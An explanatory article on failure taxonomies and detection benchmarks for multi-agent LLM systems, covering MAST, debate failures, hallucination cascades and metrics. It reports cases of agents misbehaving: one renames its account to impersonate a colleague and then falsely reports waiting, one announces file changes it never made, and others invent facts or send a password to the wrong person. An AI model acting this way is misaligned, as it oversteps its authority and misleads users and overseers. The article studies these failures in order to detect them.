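# How multi-agent LLM systems fail, and how benchmarks test the detection of their failures

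## What is a multi-agent LLM system, and what counts as a failure?

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several agents, each driven by a large language model (LLM), exchange messages to complete a task. Developers build such systems for programming, web research and planning, usually in the hope that specialised agents can split a large job, work in parallel and check one another. But one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input, a weakness that a lone model does not have. Since about 2025, researchers have collected records of failed runs, sorted the failures by type and built tests of how well software detects them.

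### Agents, teams and traces

An agent has three parts in the definition that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, use: a prompt with its instructions, the conversation so far, which serves as its state, and a way to act on its surroundings, mostly through tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The agent works in a loop, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write as

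$$\alpha_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t}), \qquad o_{i,t} = E(\alpha_{i,t}), \qquad h_{i,t+1} = f_i(h_{i,t}, \alpha_{i,t}, o_{i,t}).$$

At step $t$, agent $i$ uses its history $h$ to choose an action $\alpha$, the environment $E$ returns an observation $o$, and the function $f$ appends both to the history. The last equation matters most for studying failures because it never removes an entry. A false statement that enters the history therefore stays there for every later decision unless the developer adds a step that removes it. A model that criticises its own drafts still counts as one agent here, since all its decisions run through a single loop.

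A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts topologies by where decisions are made. In a centralised system, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns the work and collects the results. In a distributed system, the agents communicate directly and decide locally who does what. In a hybrid system, a planner sits above the other agents but leaves them some freedom. Agents can work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as input, or in parallel, with their outputs merged at the end.

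Teams pay for this with lost detail. A single agent keeps its whole history, whereas a team has to squeeze what each member knows into messages. Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that errors in the record of a run grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked in isolation before the software pooled their outputs. Under a coordinator that checked outputs before combining them, the factor was 4.4. (This is no verdict on teams as such: in the same experiments the result against a single agent ranged from 80.8% better, on financial reasoning, to 70.0% worse, on sequential planning.)

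That record of a run is called a trace. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework for agent teams, logs a typical trace, which includes the start and end of the application and of each agent, every model call and tool use, durations, token counts and the text that the models produced. Many tools store the same material as a tree of "spans", each a unit of activity, such as a single tool call inside an agent's turn. The traces that Cemri and colleagues read averaged over 15,000 lines.

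The contents of a trace depend on the logging settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for this kind of logging, call for an error type whenever an operation ends in an error and recommend token counts, but they make the agent's instructions and messages opt-in. A team that logs only the defaults may therefore know how long each operation took but not what the agents told each other.

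### A wrong hotel price

A travel-planning system might have three agents that work in sequence. A user wants four nights in Lisbon in June and has €600 for the hotel and activities. The researcher agent opens a hotel's page and finds a table of prices, with €95 a night for January and €180 for June. It reads the wrong row and sends the planner the hotel's name with "€95 a night". The planner multiplies by four, gets €380, and spends the remaining €220 on a boat trip and museum tickets. The writer turns the plan into an itinerary with a stated total of €600, but the hotel alone will cost €720.

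The fault is the researcher's misreading, and the failure is the itinerary that the user receives and cannot afford. Engineers drew this distinction long before language models. In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defined a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. It placed the error between the fault and the failure and defined it as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Here the error is the figure of €95 in the planner's history. Many errors never cause a failure. If the planner had reopened the hotel's page, or if the user had wanted to travel in January, the same misreading would have done no damage.

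Whether something counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) draws it between an agent and the servers that supply its tools, so a server's failure to answer counts as an external fault. Likewise, in the travel team, the researcher's message is a failure of the researcher and a fault in the planner's input.

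Naming the fault also takes judgement. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and one could reasonably blame the designer who never told the researcher to report dates along with prices. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) settle such cases with a rule that picks the earliest candidate fault whose consequences reach the failure. They call it a specification fault if the brief was defective, a fabrication if an agent asserted something it had never observed, and an integration fault if the agent misread or dropped something in its input. Under these definitions, the hotel price would be an integration fault.

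Every operation in the Lisbon run succeeded. The page loaded, the messages arrived, the models answered, and no error type appears in the trace. The run is an example of a silent failure, one that produces no immediate error signal. Silent failures also occur in real systems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in one agent system in daily use, describes a logging bug that saved a web server's error page (an HTTP 400, the code for a bad request) where the system expected news. The model downstream treated the error text as source material and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to its user as a routine digest.

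### Missed goals, harm and cost

The Lisbon itinerary is a failure by any definition, because the user asked for a plan within a budget and did not get one. Other runs are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues define a task specification as $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$, where $G$ is the goal, $I$ is a set of conditions that must hold throughout, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agents may take, and $B$ is a resource budget. For the travel team, $G$ might be an itinerary under €600, $I$ might require every price to come from a page the researcher opened, $\mathcal{A}$ might include searching but not booking, and $B$ might be fifty tool calls. A run can reach the goal and still violate the specification if the planner books a non-refundable room without asking, or if the researcher exceeds the tool-call limit by opening the same page four hundred times.

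Wang and colleagues use a trace from a simulated software company as their running example. The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository and then start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It missed the goal, changed a record it had no authority to change, and wasted 22 minutes.

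Studies choose differently among these meanings. Cemri and colleagues count a run as failed when the system misses its task objectives. Solomon and colleagues look for departures from normal behaviour, which brings in attacks through hostile text and runaway use of resources, whether or not the final answer survives. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave attacks out but score harm separately from success: they measure the share of tasks without a violation, $S_{\text{comp}}$, grade each violating task by its worst violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and combine the two as

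$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}}),$$

where $S_{\text{harm}}$ is one minus the average grade. They then keep this figure out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would look fine in an average.

Failure rates from two papers may not measure the same thing, because the papers may define failure differently. The definition also affects which runs are counted within a single study. Wang and colleagues annotated 96 runs but report outcome statistics on 95, because one run reached the right answer by a faulty procedure.

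### Why a success rate is not a diagnosis

Suppose the travel team delivers an affordable plan for 70 of 100 users. That number is good for ranking the team against a rival that manages 60, and it gives the developer nowhere to start. The thirty bad itineraries might come from misread tables, from invented hotels, from a planner that drops the user's dates or from a writer that rounds the prices, and each of these needs a different repair in a different agent. Nor does the faulty answer point back to its source. In the 88 runs from the public collection *Who&When* that Wang and colleagues annotated, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom came much later. A label for the symptom helps less than one would hope: they assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 failed runs, and behind it lay 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs,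 4 misread observations and 2 defective briefs. (An LLM did the annotating, without a check of its agreement with human annotators, so the exact split deserves some caution.)

Researchers have therefore divided the diagnosis of a run into separate tasks.

| Task | Correct answer for the Lisbon run | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | Something went wrong | Precision, recall, F1, false positive rate |
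| Name its kind | Misread observation | F1 for each kind, averaged |
| Find the responsible agent and step | The researcher, in its message to the planner | Share of runs with the right agent; share with the right step |
| Measure recovery | Whether the team still delivers an affordable plan after the misreading | Success rate with faults, relative to the rate without |

The tasks depend on each other. Qi and colleagues define attribution, the search for the responsible agent and step, only for runs already judged to be failures, so a method that scores well on attribution may be useless for detecting failures. Skill at one task also doesn't carry over to the next. *TRAIL* (2025) is a set of agent traces in which annotators marked each error's category and location. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each of TRAIL's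 programming traces whole. The model scored 0.50 out of 1 on the categories, but only 7% of the locations it named were correct. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, and they used the model as a baseline for their own method, but a gap that large is hard to explain by a weak prompt alone.

Recovery needs a comparison between runs. Rabanser and colleagues run the same tasks twice, once normally and once with deliberately introduced faults such as tool timeouts, and compute

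$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right).$$

Dividing the tasks a team solves under faults by those it solves normally gives 0.75 for a team that drops from 80 of 100 to 60, but a perfect 1 for a team that solves only 20 in both conditions, so the ratio means little without the baseline. Wang and colleagues instead examine whether the agents' response removed the false belief, and no response fully did in their 95 runs. But they sampled only failed runs, so a team that corrected the false hotel price would have succeeded and been left out.

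### The metrics

For detection, each trace falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a failed run that the detector flags, a false positive (FP) a normal run that it flags, a false negative (FN) a failed run that it passes, and a true negative (TN) a normal run that it passes. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

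Suppose 20 of 100 traces failed, and a detector flags 25, of which 15 are real failures. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75, its F1 is about 0.67, and its false positive rate is 10/80, or 0.125. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 0.85, only slightly better than the 0.80 a detector would get by never flagging anything.

Precision also depends on how common failures are. If the same detector checks 820 runs, of which 20 fail, and its recall and false positive rate are unchanged, it still catches 15 failures but now raises 100 false alarms, so its precision drops to 0.13. Failures tend to be more common in benchmarks than in working systems, so a detector's precision and F1 on a benchmark can be much higher than they would be in use.

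The term "localization accuracy" can also be misleading. Madvil and colleagues use it for the share of predicted error locations that match an annotated one, which is a precision as defined above. A method that predicts one location correctly and misses nine others therefore still scores 100%. Attribution scores are easier to interpret alongside the odds of guessing correctly, since a random guess has a one in three chance of picking the right agent out of three but only a one in sixty chance of picking the right step out of sixty.

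All these scores compare a detector with ground-truth labels, and the labels come from annotators who may disagree. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement after correcting for what chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators read 100 traces, each marks 20 as failed, and they agree on 90. If they had marked traces independently at those rates, they would both have said "failed" with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ and both "fine" with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so $p_e = 0.68$. Kappa is then $(0.90 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.6875$, or about 0.69.

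If each annotator instead marks only 5 traces as failed and they again agree on 90, they must have picked entirely different traces. Chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to about −0.05, although the raw agreement is still 90%. A similar gap appears when a language model is the annotator. When Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 label traces without worked examples, its accuracy against human experts was 0.89 but its kappa was 0.58. Even a high kappa only shows that annotators apply the definitions in the same way. They can still make the same mistake, for example if both skip the hotel's price table and conclude that the Lisbon run went well.

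## What kinds of failure appear when researchers read the traces?

Cemri and colleagues read traces first and then named the failures they found. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three categories.

### From 150 traces to 1,642

The first 150 traces came from five frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing code. AG2 is a general toolkit, which the researchers used for maths problems. AppWorld provides mock versions of services such as Gmail and Spotify, each with its own agent under a common supervisor. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading the traces, without preset categories. Using grounded theory, a method from the social sciences, they noted the failures they saw, compared each note with notes on other traces, grouped the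 ones that matched, and stopped when further traces yielded no new groups.

Three annotators then labelled the same five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, adding, merging or dropping modes where necessary. After three such rounds, on 15 traces in all, Cohen's kappa was 0.88. That is high, but the annotators had just spent about ten hours agreeing on how to read the definitions, and a newcomer might well apply them differently. Agreement was 0.79 in a harder test on traces from Magentic-One and OpenManus, two general-purpose assistants whose traces had not been used to write the definitions. The published set of traces labelled by three people contains only 21, so this second test probably used about six.

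For the rest, Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as an LLM judge. They gave it a trace, the definitions and some worked examples, and it marked each mode as present or absent. Its kappa against the experts was 0.77, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.77, so it missed nearly a quarter of the labels that the experts assigned. It cost an average of $1.80 per trace, cheap enough to extend the dataset, MAST-Data, to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. People labelled 210 of these, and the other 1,432 have only o1's labels.

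(Anyone comparing results should check which version of the data they come from. The conference abstract by Cemri and colleagues gives "1000+" traces, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a catalogue entry, lists 1,242. That is exactly the number left after removing the 400 traces from two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama.)

### The 14 failure modes

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
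|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement. A user wanted a Wordle game without a fixed word bank, and ChatDev wrote one with a fixed list. | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent oversteps or neglects its role. ChatDev's product chief closed a discussion without the chief executive's consent. | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes finished steps. | 15.7% |
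| | Loss of conversation history | An agent falls back to an earlier state of the conversation. One had already worked around a missing software library, then reported that somebody still had to install it. | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not notice that they should stop. One agent correctly found a maths problem unsolvable, and its partner kept telling it to continue. | 12.4% |
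| Inter-agent misalignment (32.35%) | Conversation reset | The dialogue starts over without cause and loses its progress. | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses where it should have asked. One needed an access token for Spotify and used the account password. | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The agents drift to another question. They worked out what a man had spent at a market, then answered with the money he had left. | 7.4% |
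| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something that another needs. A phone agent never told its supervisor the required username format, and the logins failed. | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a colleague's contribution. One confirmed a colleague's answer of 49 hours and still submitted its own answer of 14. | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its reasoning. HyperAgent's navigator worked out a fix, then sent the planner only the old code. | 13.2% |
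| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The work stops before it is complete. An editor agent announced a change to a file that it had never made. | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check covers too little. A chess program passed review because it compiled, although it did not follow the rules of chess. | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but does not properly validate the result. | 9.1% |

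The table's percentages are almost certainly shares of all the labels assigned, since they add up to 100.05 although one trace can carry several labels. They cannot be shares of the 1,642 traces. Step repetition, at 15.7%, would then appear in only 258 traces, but Cemri and colleagues report it in 327 of the 400 traces (82%) from the two open models alone. The 15.7% therefore does not mean that about one run in six repeats its steps.

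Similar failures can receive different labels. In the HyperAgent run in the table, the navigator found a fix but did not pass it to the planner, and the failure was labeled "reasoning–action mismatch". In another HyperAgent run, the navigator did much the same, but the label was "information withholding". Reasoning–action mismatch accounts for 13.2% of the labels and information withholding for 0.85%, so a few such decisions could change the ranking of the rarer modes. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between pairs of modes, and they warn that an automated judge may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

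The name "inter-agent misalignment" also fits only part of the category. Two-fifths of the category's labels are for mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its own action, which a lone agent can commit just as easily. The two modes that most clearly need a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, together account for 2.75% of all labels.

### Does the team's design matter more than the model?

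Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how developers organise the agents, and conjecture that better models alone will not remove them. Their best-known evidence comes from ChatDev, where they kept GPT-4o as the model and changed the organisation. On 32 programming tasks, ranging from a BMI calculator to two-player chess, the original team succeeded 25.0% of the time. The rate rose to 34.4% with new instructions that let only superior agents close a discussion and required testers to look for edge cases. It was 40.6% with a new topology that sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review.

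The reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6% are percentage points, equal to three and five more working programs on 32 tasks. The most favorable case for the redesigned team is that it solved all eight programs the original had solved, plus five others. If the redesign made no difference, each of those five changes would have been equally likely to favor either team, and the probability that all five favored the same one is $2 \times 0.5^5 = 0.0625$. Even in this case, the larger gain misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

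Their maths experiment is more reliable, with 200 exercises and six repetitions. With GPT-4o, AG2's accuracy rose from 84.25% to 89.00% with a better prompt and to 88.83% with a team of three specialised agents. With GPT-4, the better prompt again added about five points, but the three-agent team added less than one, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.4$).

Showing that design matters *more* than the model takes an experiment that varies both. The appendix contains one, although Cemri and colleagues use it to compare models (the two open ones with each other, and both with closed ones) and do not weigh the model against the design. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with each of the two open models, 100 runs per combination. Adding up their counts for the 14 modes gives these totals:

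| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 293 | 213 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 801 | 580 |

The choice of model affected the number of failure labels more than the choice of framework did. Switching from MetaGPT to ChatDev multiplies the number of labels by about 1.4 with either model, while switching from Qwen to CodeLlama multiplies it by about 2.7 in either framework. The two models differ greatly in size, however, and a closer pair would narrow the gap. The framework's design can still make a large difference to a single failure mode. With Qwen, agents failed to recognise the stopping point in 94 ChatDev runs and only 3 MetaGPT runs. With CodeLlama, the counts were 97 and 76, so MetaGPT's advantage seems to depend on a reasonably capable model.

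The category called "system design" doesn't settle the matter either, since its labels also respond to the difficulty of the task. AG2 averaged 0.53 system-design failures per run on school maths and 1.19 on olympiad problems, with no change in design. (The comparison is less clean than it looks. Cemri and colleagues describe the model as fixed at GPT-4o, but their list of traces gives other models for the school maths.)

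Some failures can fairly be blamed on either the model or the code around it. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt more than 20 published methods in one code base and examined why they fail. One of them, AgentVerse, starts by having a model recruit the team by listing a set number of agents in a fixed format. Qwen-2.5-14B often got the format wrong, and the run ended without an answer. These errors caused 57% of AgentVerse's failures on the maths benchmark MATH, 53% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and about 22% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. (The GPQA figures add up to 102%, so one of them is a misprint.) Huang and colleagues chose this case because its scores were unusually bad, so it is weak evidence of how common format errors are in general. A developer could fix these errors with either a larger model or a more forgiving parser.

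### Newer models, and an agent without a team

The closed models in MAST-Data are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks are all benchmark tasks. Some are deliberately easy, such as writing a Tic-Tac-Toe or Sudoku program, for which solutions are widely available online. The percentages in the table may therefore be quite different for current models on real work.

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), from IBM and the MAST group, applied the taxonomy to newer models in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*. They studied 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which an agent investigates faults in computer systems as an on-call engineer would. Gemini-3-Flash had a mean recall of 75.5% and showed 2.6 failure modes per failed run. GPT-OSS-120B had a recall of 12.4% and showed 5.3 modes, and Kimi-K2 fell between them on both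 measures. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of runs, and Gemini in none. All three models ran inside the same kind of agent, so these differences are hard to attribute to agent design.

That agent also had no teammates, yet Sebin and colleagues found reasoning–action mismatches in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces. This confirms that much of "inter-agent misalignment" does not depend on having several agents.

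A failure label also doesn't necessarily mean that something went wrong. Kimi-K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its *successful* runs, because checking whether a server has recovered requires querying the same metric more than once. Both groups of researchers therefore try to separate fatal modes from harmless ones. Cemri and colleagues report that failing to recognise the stopping point occurs almost only in failed runs, but their percentages fit about 30 runs each of ChatDev and MetaGPT. If so, the finding rests on two failed runs per system. Sebin and colleagues reach the same conclusion with more data. They are less consistent about incorrect verification, which they call the strongest predictor of failure but later list among the flaws from which runs recover. Both claims could be true if the flaw is common in successful runs and even more common in failed ones, as it is for Gemini, but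 then its presence would not reliably indicate that a run had failed.

*TRACE* (2026), a larger study with newer models, covers around 10,000 runs and seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5. It sorts failures by the ability the model lacked: action and planning, monitoring, or evaluating the outcome. These categories divide failures differently from MAST's, so the results cannot show whether any of the 14 modes has become rarer.

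### What the 14 modes leave out

MAST deliberately excludes hallucination. Cemri and colleagues accept that it causes some failures, but they wanted modes that a developer could reduce through better organisation or checking, without waiting for a better model. They therefore label failures that involve invented content as other modes. They classify the editor's imaginary change to a file as premature termination. In one of their maths problems, a woman buys 20 fish, but the problem doesn't give the price. The assistant entered $20 for the fish, and they labelled the failure "no or incomplete verification".

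These labels are defensible, since a proper check would have caught both mistakes. But nobody can use the dataset to count the failures that began with a fabrication. The number might be large, since fabrications caused more than a third of the incorrect verifications that Wang and colleagues examined.

MAST also has no mode for a tool that breaks. OWL-Roleplaying, a multi-agent assistant, failed on 66% of the tasks when Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 on the tool-heavy benchmark GAIA. Errors in tool use accounted for 45.0% of the failures, and wrong final answers for 36.7%. An annotator with only MAST's 14 modes would have to describe the runs with tool errors by what the agents did after the tool failed.

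The number of failures also depends on how answers are scored. Huang and colleagues scored AgentVerse's answers on MATH with an LLM judge and got 79.0% correct. With a rule that matches the text of the answer, they got 25.6%. The LLM-based scoring methods had over 98% agreement with human judgement, compared with at most 65% for the rules. Researchers who relied on such a rule would spend much of their effort diagnosing runs whose only fault was the format of the answer.

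Harmful conduct can go uncounted because Cemri and colleagues define failure as a missed objective. The run in which an agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" would have counted as a success if the person it wrote to had known where the repository was. The closest MAST failure mode, disobeying a role, would group this agent with a reviewer that starts writing code.

### How debates go wrong

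Most of the systems used to build MAST divide a job among their agents, but *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates, in which all the agents work on the same question. Three, five or seven agents first answered independently and stated their confidence. In most of the tasks, they then saw one another's answers and explanations and could revise their own, for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer. The study ran 7,300 tasks on open models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS with 120 billion, on subjects that included medicine, finance, ethics and programming. The final answer was wrong in 3,543 runs, and 3,211 of these had lasted more than one round. The paper's taxonomy is based on those 3,211 traces.

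Pitre and colleagues set six broad categories in advance, while the MAST readers started with none. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed debate and proposed tags for what had gone wrong, and a clustering procedure, with GPT-4.1-mini as reviewer, turned the tags into about two dozen finer labels. In a human check much larger than MAST's, three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and described the errors in their own words before they saw the list, and 93.4% of those errors fitted one of the finer labels. The automatic labels reached an F1 of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the finer ones, measured against the labels that the annotators finally agreed on.

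A debate can have several labels, because an agent may misread the evidence in round one, persuade the others in round two and dismiss a correction in round three. Pitre and colleagues report the share of debates with each label, so the shares do not add up to 100%. For comparison, they labelled 500 multi-round debates that ended with the correct answer. The table leaves out programming because they had no such comparison for it.

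| Category | What goes wrong | Failed debates | Successful debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | The group meets an objection or correction and fails to use it | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus and decision | The group settles too early or keeps switching answers | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination | The moderator, the roles or the protocol cause or worsen an error | 53% | 14% |
| Tools and evidence | Agents miss, misread or invent evidence | 38% | 39% |
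| Reasoning | An agent misunderstands the question or draws a bad inference | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | Agents fail to share or challenge one another's reasoning | 18% | 35% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that groups fail because they do not recover from mistakes, and that the mistakes are about as common in successful debates. This is plausible, but the top row of the table makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a group that talks for several rounds and still ends up wrong has failed to recover almost by definition. The labelling also differed between the columns. The prompt for failed debates was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while the model that labelled successful debates was not told the outcome. For this reason, the researchers trust only the large gaps, such as the one for premature consensus, which they found in 71% of failed debates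 and 20% of successful ones.

Counting answers avoids the problem, because no judge has to interpret the discussion. Pitre and colleagues found that the initial majority was wrong in about 61% of debates, and that the group recovered in about a third of those. Agents who started with the right answer lost to the group in 13.5% of all debates, while a correct minority prevailed in 5.8%. Dissenters did worse in larger groups; with seven agents, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. Discussion still did more good than harm overall, since it turned a correct majority wrong in only 3.6% of debates. On ethical questions, however, it turned a correct majority wrong in 12.3% of debates and corrected a wrong majority in 3.3%.

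These experiments also bear on the argument about design because, in debates at least, access to evidence affected the failure rate far more than the arrangement of the agents. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven, assigning roles or adding a supervisor had no detectable effect on the overall rate. Arrangement may matter more in long projects where agents work through shared files or memory, but the corpus contains none.

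### Predicting an error one round ahead

The last experiment by Pitre and colleagues uses the taxonomy to warn of errors before they begin. They took 304 debates, half of them correct, and had a language model mark the round in which each of three errors started. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict after each round whether a given error would begin in the next. Its input is 40 numbers, such as the size of the majority, how many agents have just changed their answer and how confident the agents claim to be. The input doesn't include the text of the debate.

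| Error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Failed recovery after a disagreement | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Failed recovery after an agent answers "unknown" | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The introduction describes recall as "very high", which overstates values around 0.7. For premature consensus, the figures imply a false alarm in about 36% of the debates in which the error never occurred. The good result in the last row does not require machine learning, because a rule that warns whenever an agent abstains has a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.92, for an F1 of 0.82. The labels are also not very reliable. When Pitre and colleagues had the model annotate premature consensus twice, with nearly identical definitions, the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.62.

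GPT-4.1-mini predicted premature consensus less well than the random forest, with an F1 of 0.46, even though it read the debates. So the pattern of changing answers seems to contain a usable signal. Pitre and colleagues suggest that a warning could trigger a check of the evidence before the group settles on an answer, but they did not test whether acting on the warnings improves the group's answers.

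## How do one agent's hallucinations and biases become failures of the group?

Suppose the researcher in the Lisbon team reads the hotel's prices correctly but adds "breakfast included", which appears nowhere on the hotel's page. The planner sets aside no money for breakfast, and the writer puts "breakfast at the hotel" at the top of each day. If the user asks the team to double-check, the planner confirms the breakfast because it is in the researcher's message, and the writer confirms it because it is in the plan. All three agents now agree, but the only source for the claim is still the researcher's invention.

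Agreement among agents is good evidence only if they could have made their mistakes independently. If three agents each open the hotel's page, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly reporting breakfast, all three will be wrong in one run in a thousand. If two of them copy the first, all three will be wrong in one run in ten. The final messages look the same either way. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how repeated endorsement turns one agent's unsupported claim into a false consensus. How far the claim spreads should depend on who talks to whom, which agents hold central positions, how much they trust each other and how many rounds they talk before settling on an answer.

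### When does the next agent catch the error?

The planner can catch the researcher's invented claim about breakfast if it opens the hotel's page itself, if something else in its history contradicts the claim, such as a price list with breakfast at €14, or if it knows the hotel from its training data. Otherwise it has no reason to object. Telling the planner to review the researcher's work critically gives it no new evidence, though it might prompt the planner to ask where the claim came from.

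Later agents sometimes remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 short chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

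The hallucination score and accuracy can fall together because of how Jamshidi and colleagues calculate the score. They split each answer into single claims, compare these with a list of verified facts, and combine the result with an LLM judge's assessment. A true claim that is missing from the list therefore raises the score, and a later agent can lower it by deleting or blandly rewording such claims. The experiment is decent evidence that chains don't always amplify hallucinations, but weaker evidence that they correct them. It also used topics such as photosynthesis, which every agent already knows something about, whereas the planner is unlikely to know what a particular hotel serves for breakfast.

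### Unfaithful to what?

The planner's message about breakfast is false, but it accurately repeats what the planner was told. Whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as acting on something the agent has fabricated or misperceived in its own context. The action is unfaithful to the *task instructions* if it breaks their limits or serves a goal the user never stated. It is unfaithful to the *interaction history* if it contradicts what the agent has already done, for instance by redoing a finished step. It is unfaithful to the *environment observations* if it relies on something that isn't there, such as a nonexistent button.

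By this definition, the researcher hallucinated because its message did not match the page it had observed, but the planner did not hallucinate. A detector that compares each agent's output with that agent's input would flag the researcher's message but nothing after it. A detector that checks statements against the facts could flag all three agents, but it would need access to the hotel's page.

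Zhang and colleagues also separate hallucinated actions from merely wrong ones. In one of their runs, an agent has to message two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tries to open the chat with Mark but gets the format of the click command wrong, so the page doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mistake to ignorance of how the web interface works. They classify what the agent does next as a hallucination. It writes as if the chat with Mark were open, although the page still shows Mike's, and sends Mark's information to Mike. The distinction is clear here because the trace includes the page, but it depends on what caused an action, which a judge has to infer from text.

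Errors like this are hard to reproduce, since an agent may click correctly on the next run and never reach the dangerous moment. Zhang and colleagues therefore test single decisions:

1. They searched the failures in existing benchmarks for situations that repeatedly provoke hallucinations, and settled on six: questions outside the task's scope, unexpected changes (or non-changes) in the environment, unachievable goals, badly specified instructions, histories with repeated or erroneous actions, and pop-ups.
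2. They ran agents in six existing test environments, including simulated offices and websites, to produce such situations.
3. They saved the instructions, history and current observation just before the likely error.
4. They gave this snapshot to each model under test and asked only for the next action.
5. An LLM judge, with a prompt written for that type of situation, decided whether the action was faithful to the snapshot.

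Every model thus faces the same decision, and nobody has to rebuild the environment. However, the test ends after one action, so it can measure how often a model sends Mark's password to Mike but not whether a second agent would have stopped the message.

### AgentHallu: finding the step where it began

The benchmark *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 693 complete runs, 443 with a hallucination and 250 without. The runs average 7.6 steps and come from seven frameworks: SmolAgents, OpenDeepSearch, OpenManus, OctoTools, Magentic-One, OWL and a simple function-calling agent. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The tasks cover world knowledge, science, mathematics, general assistance and tool use.

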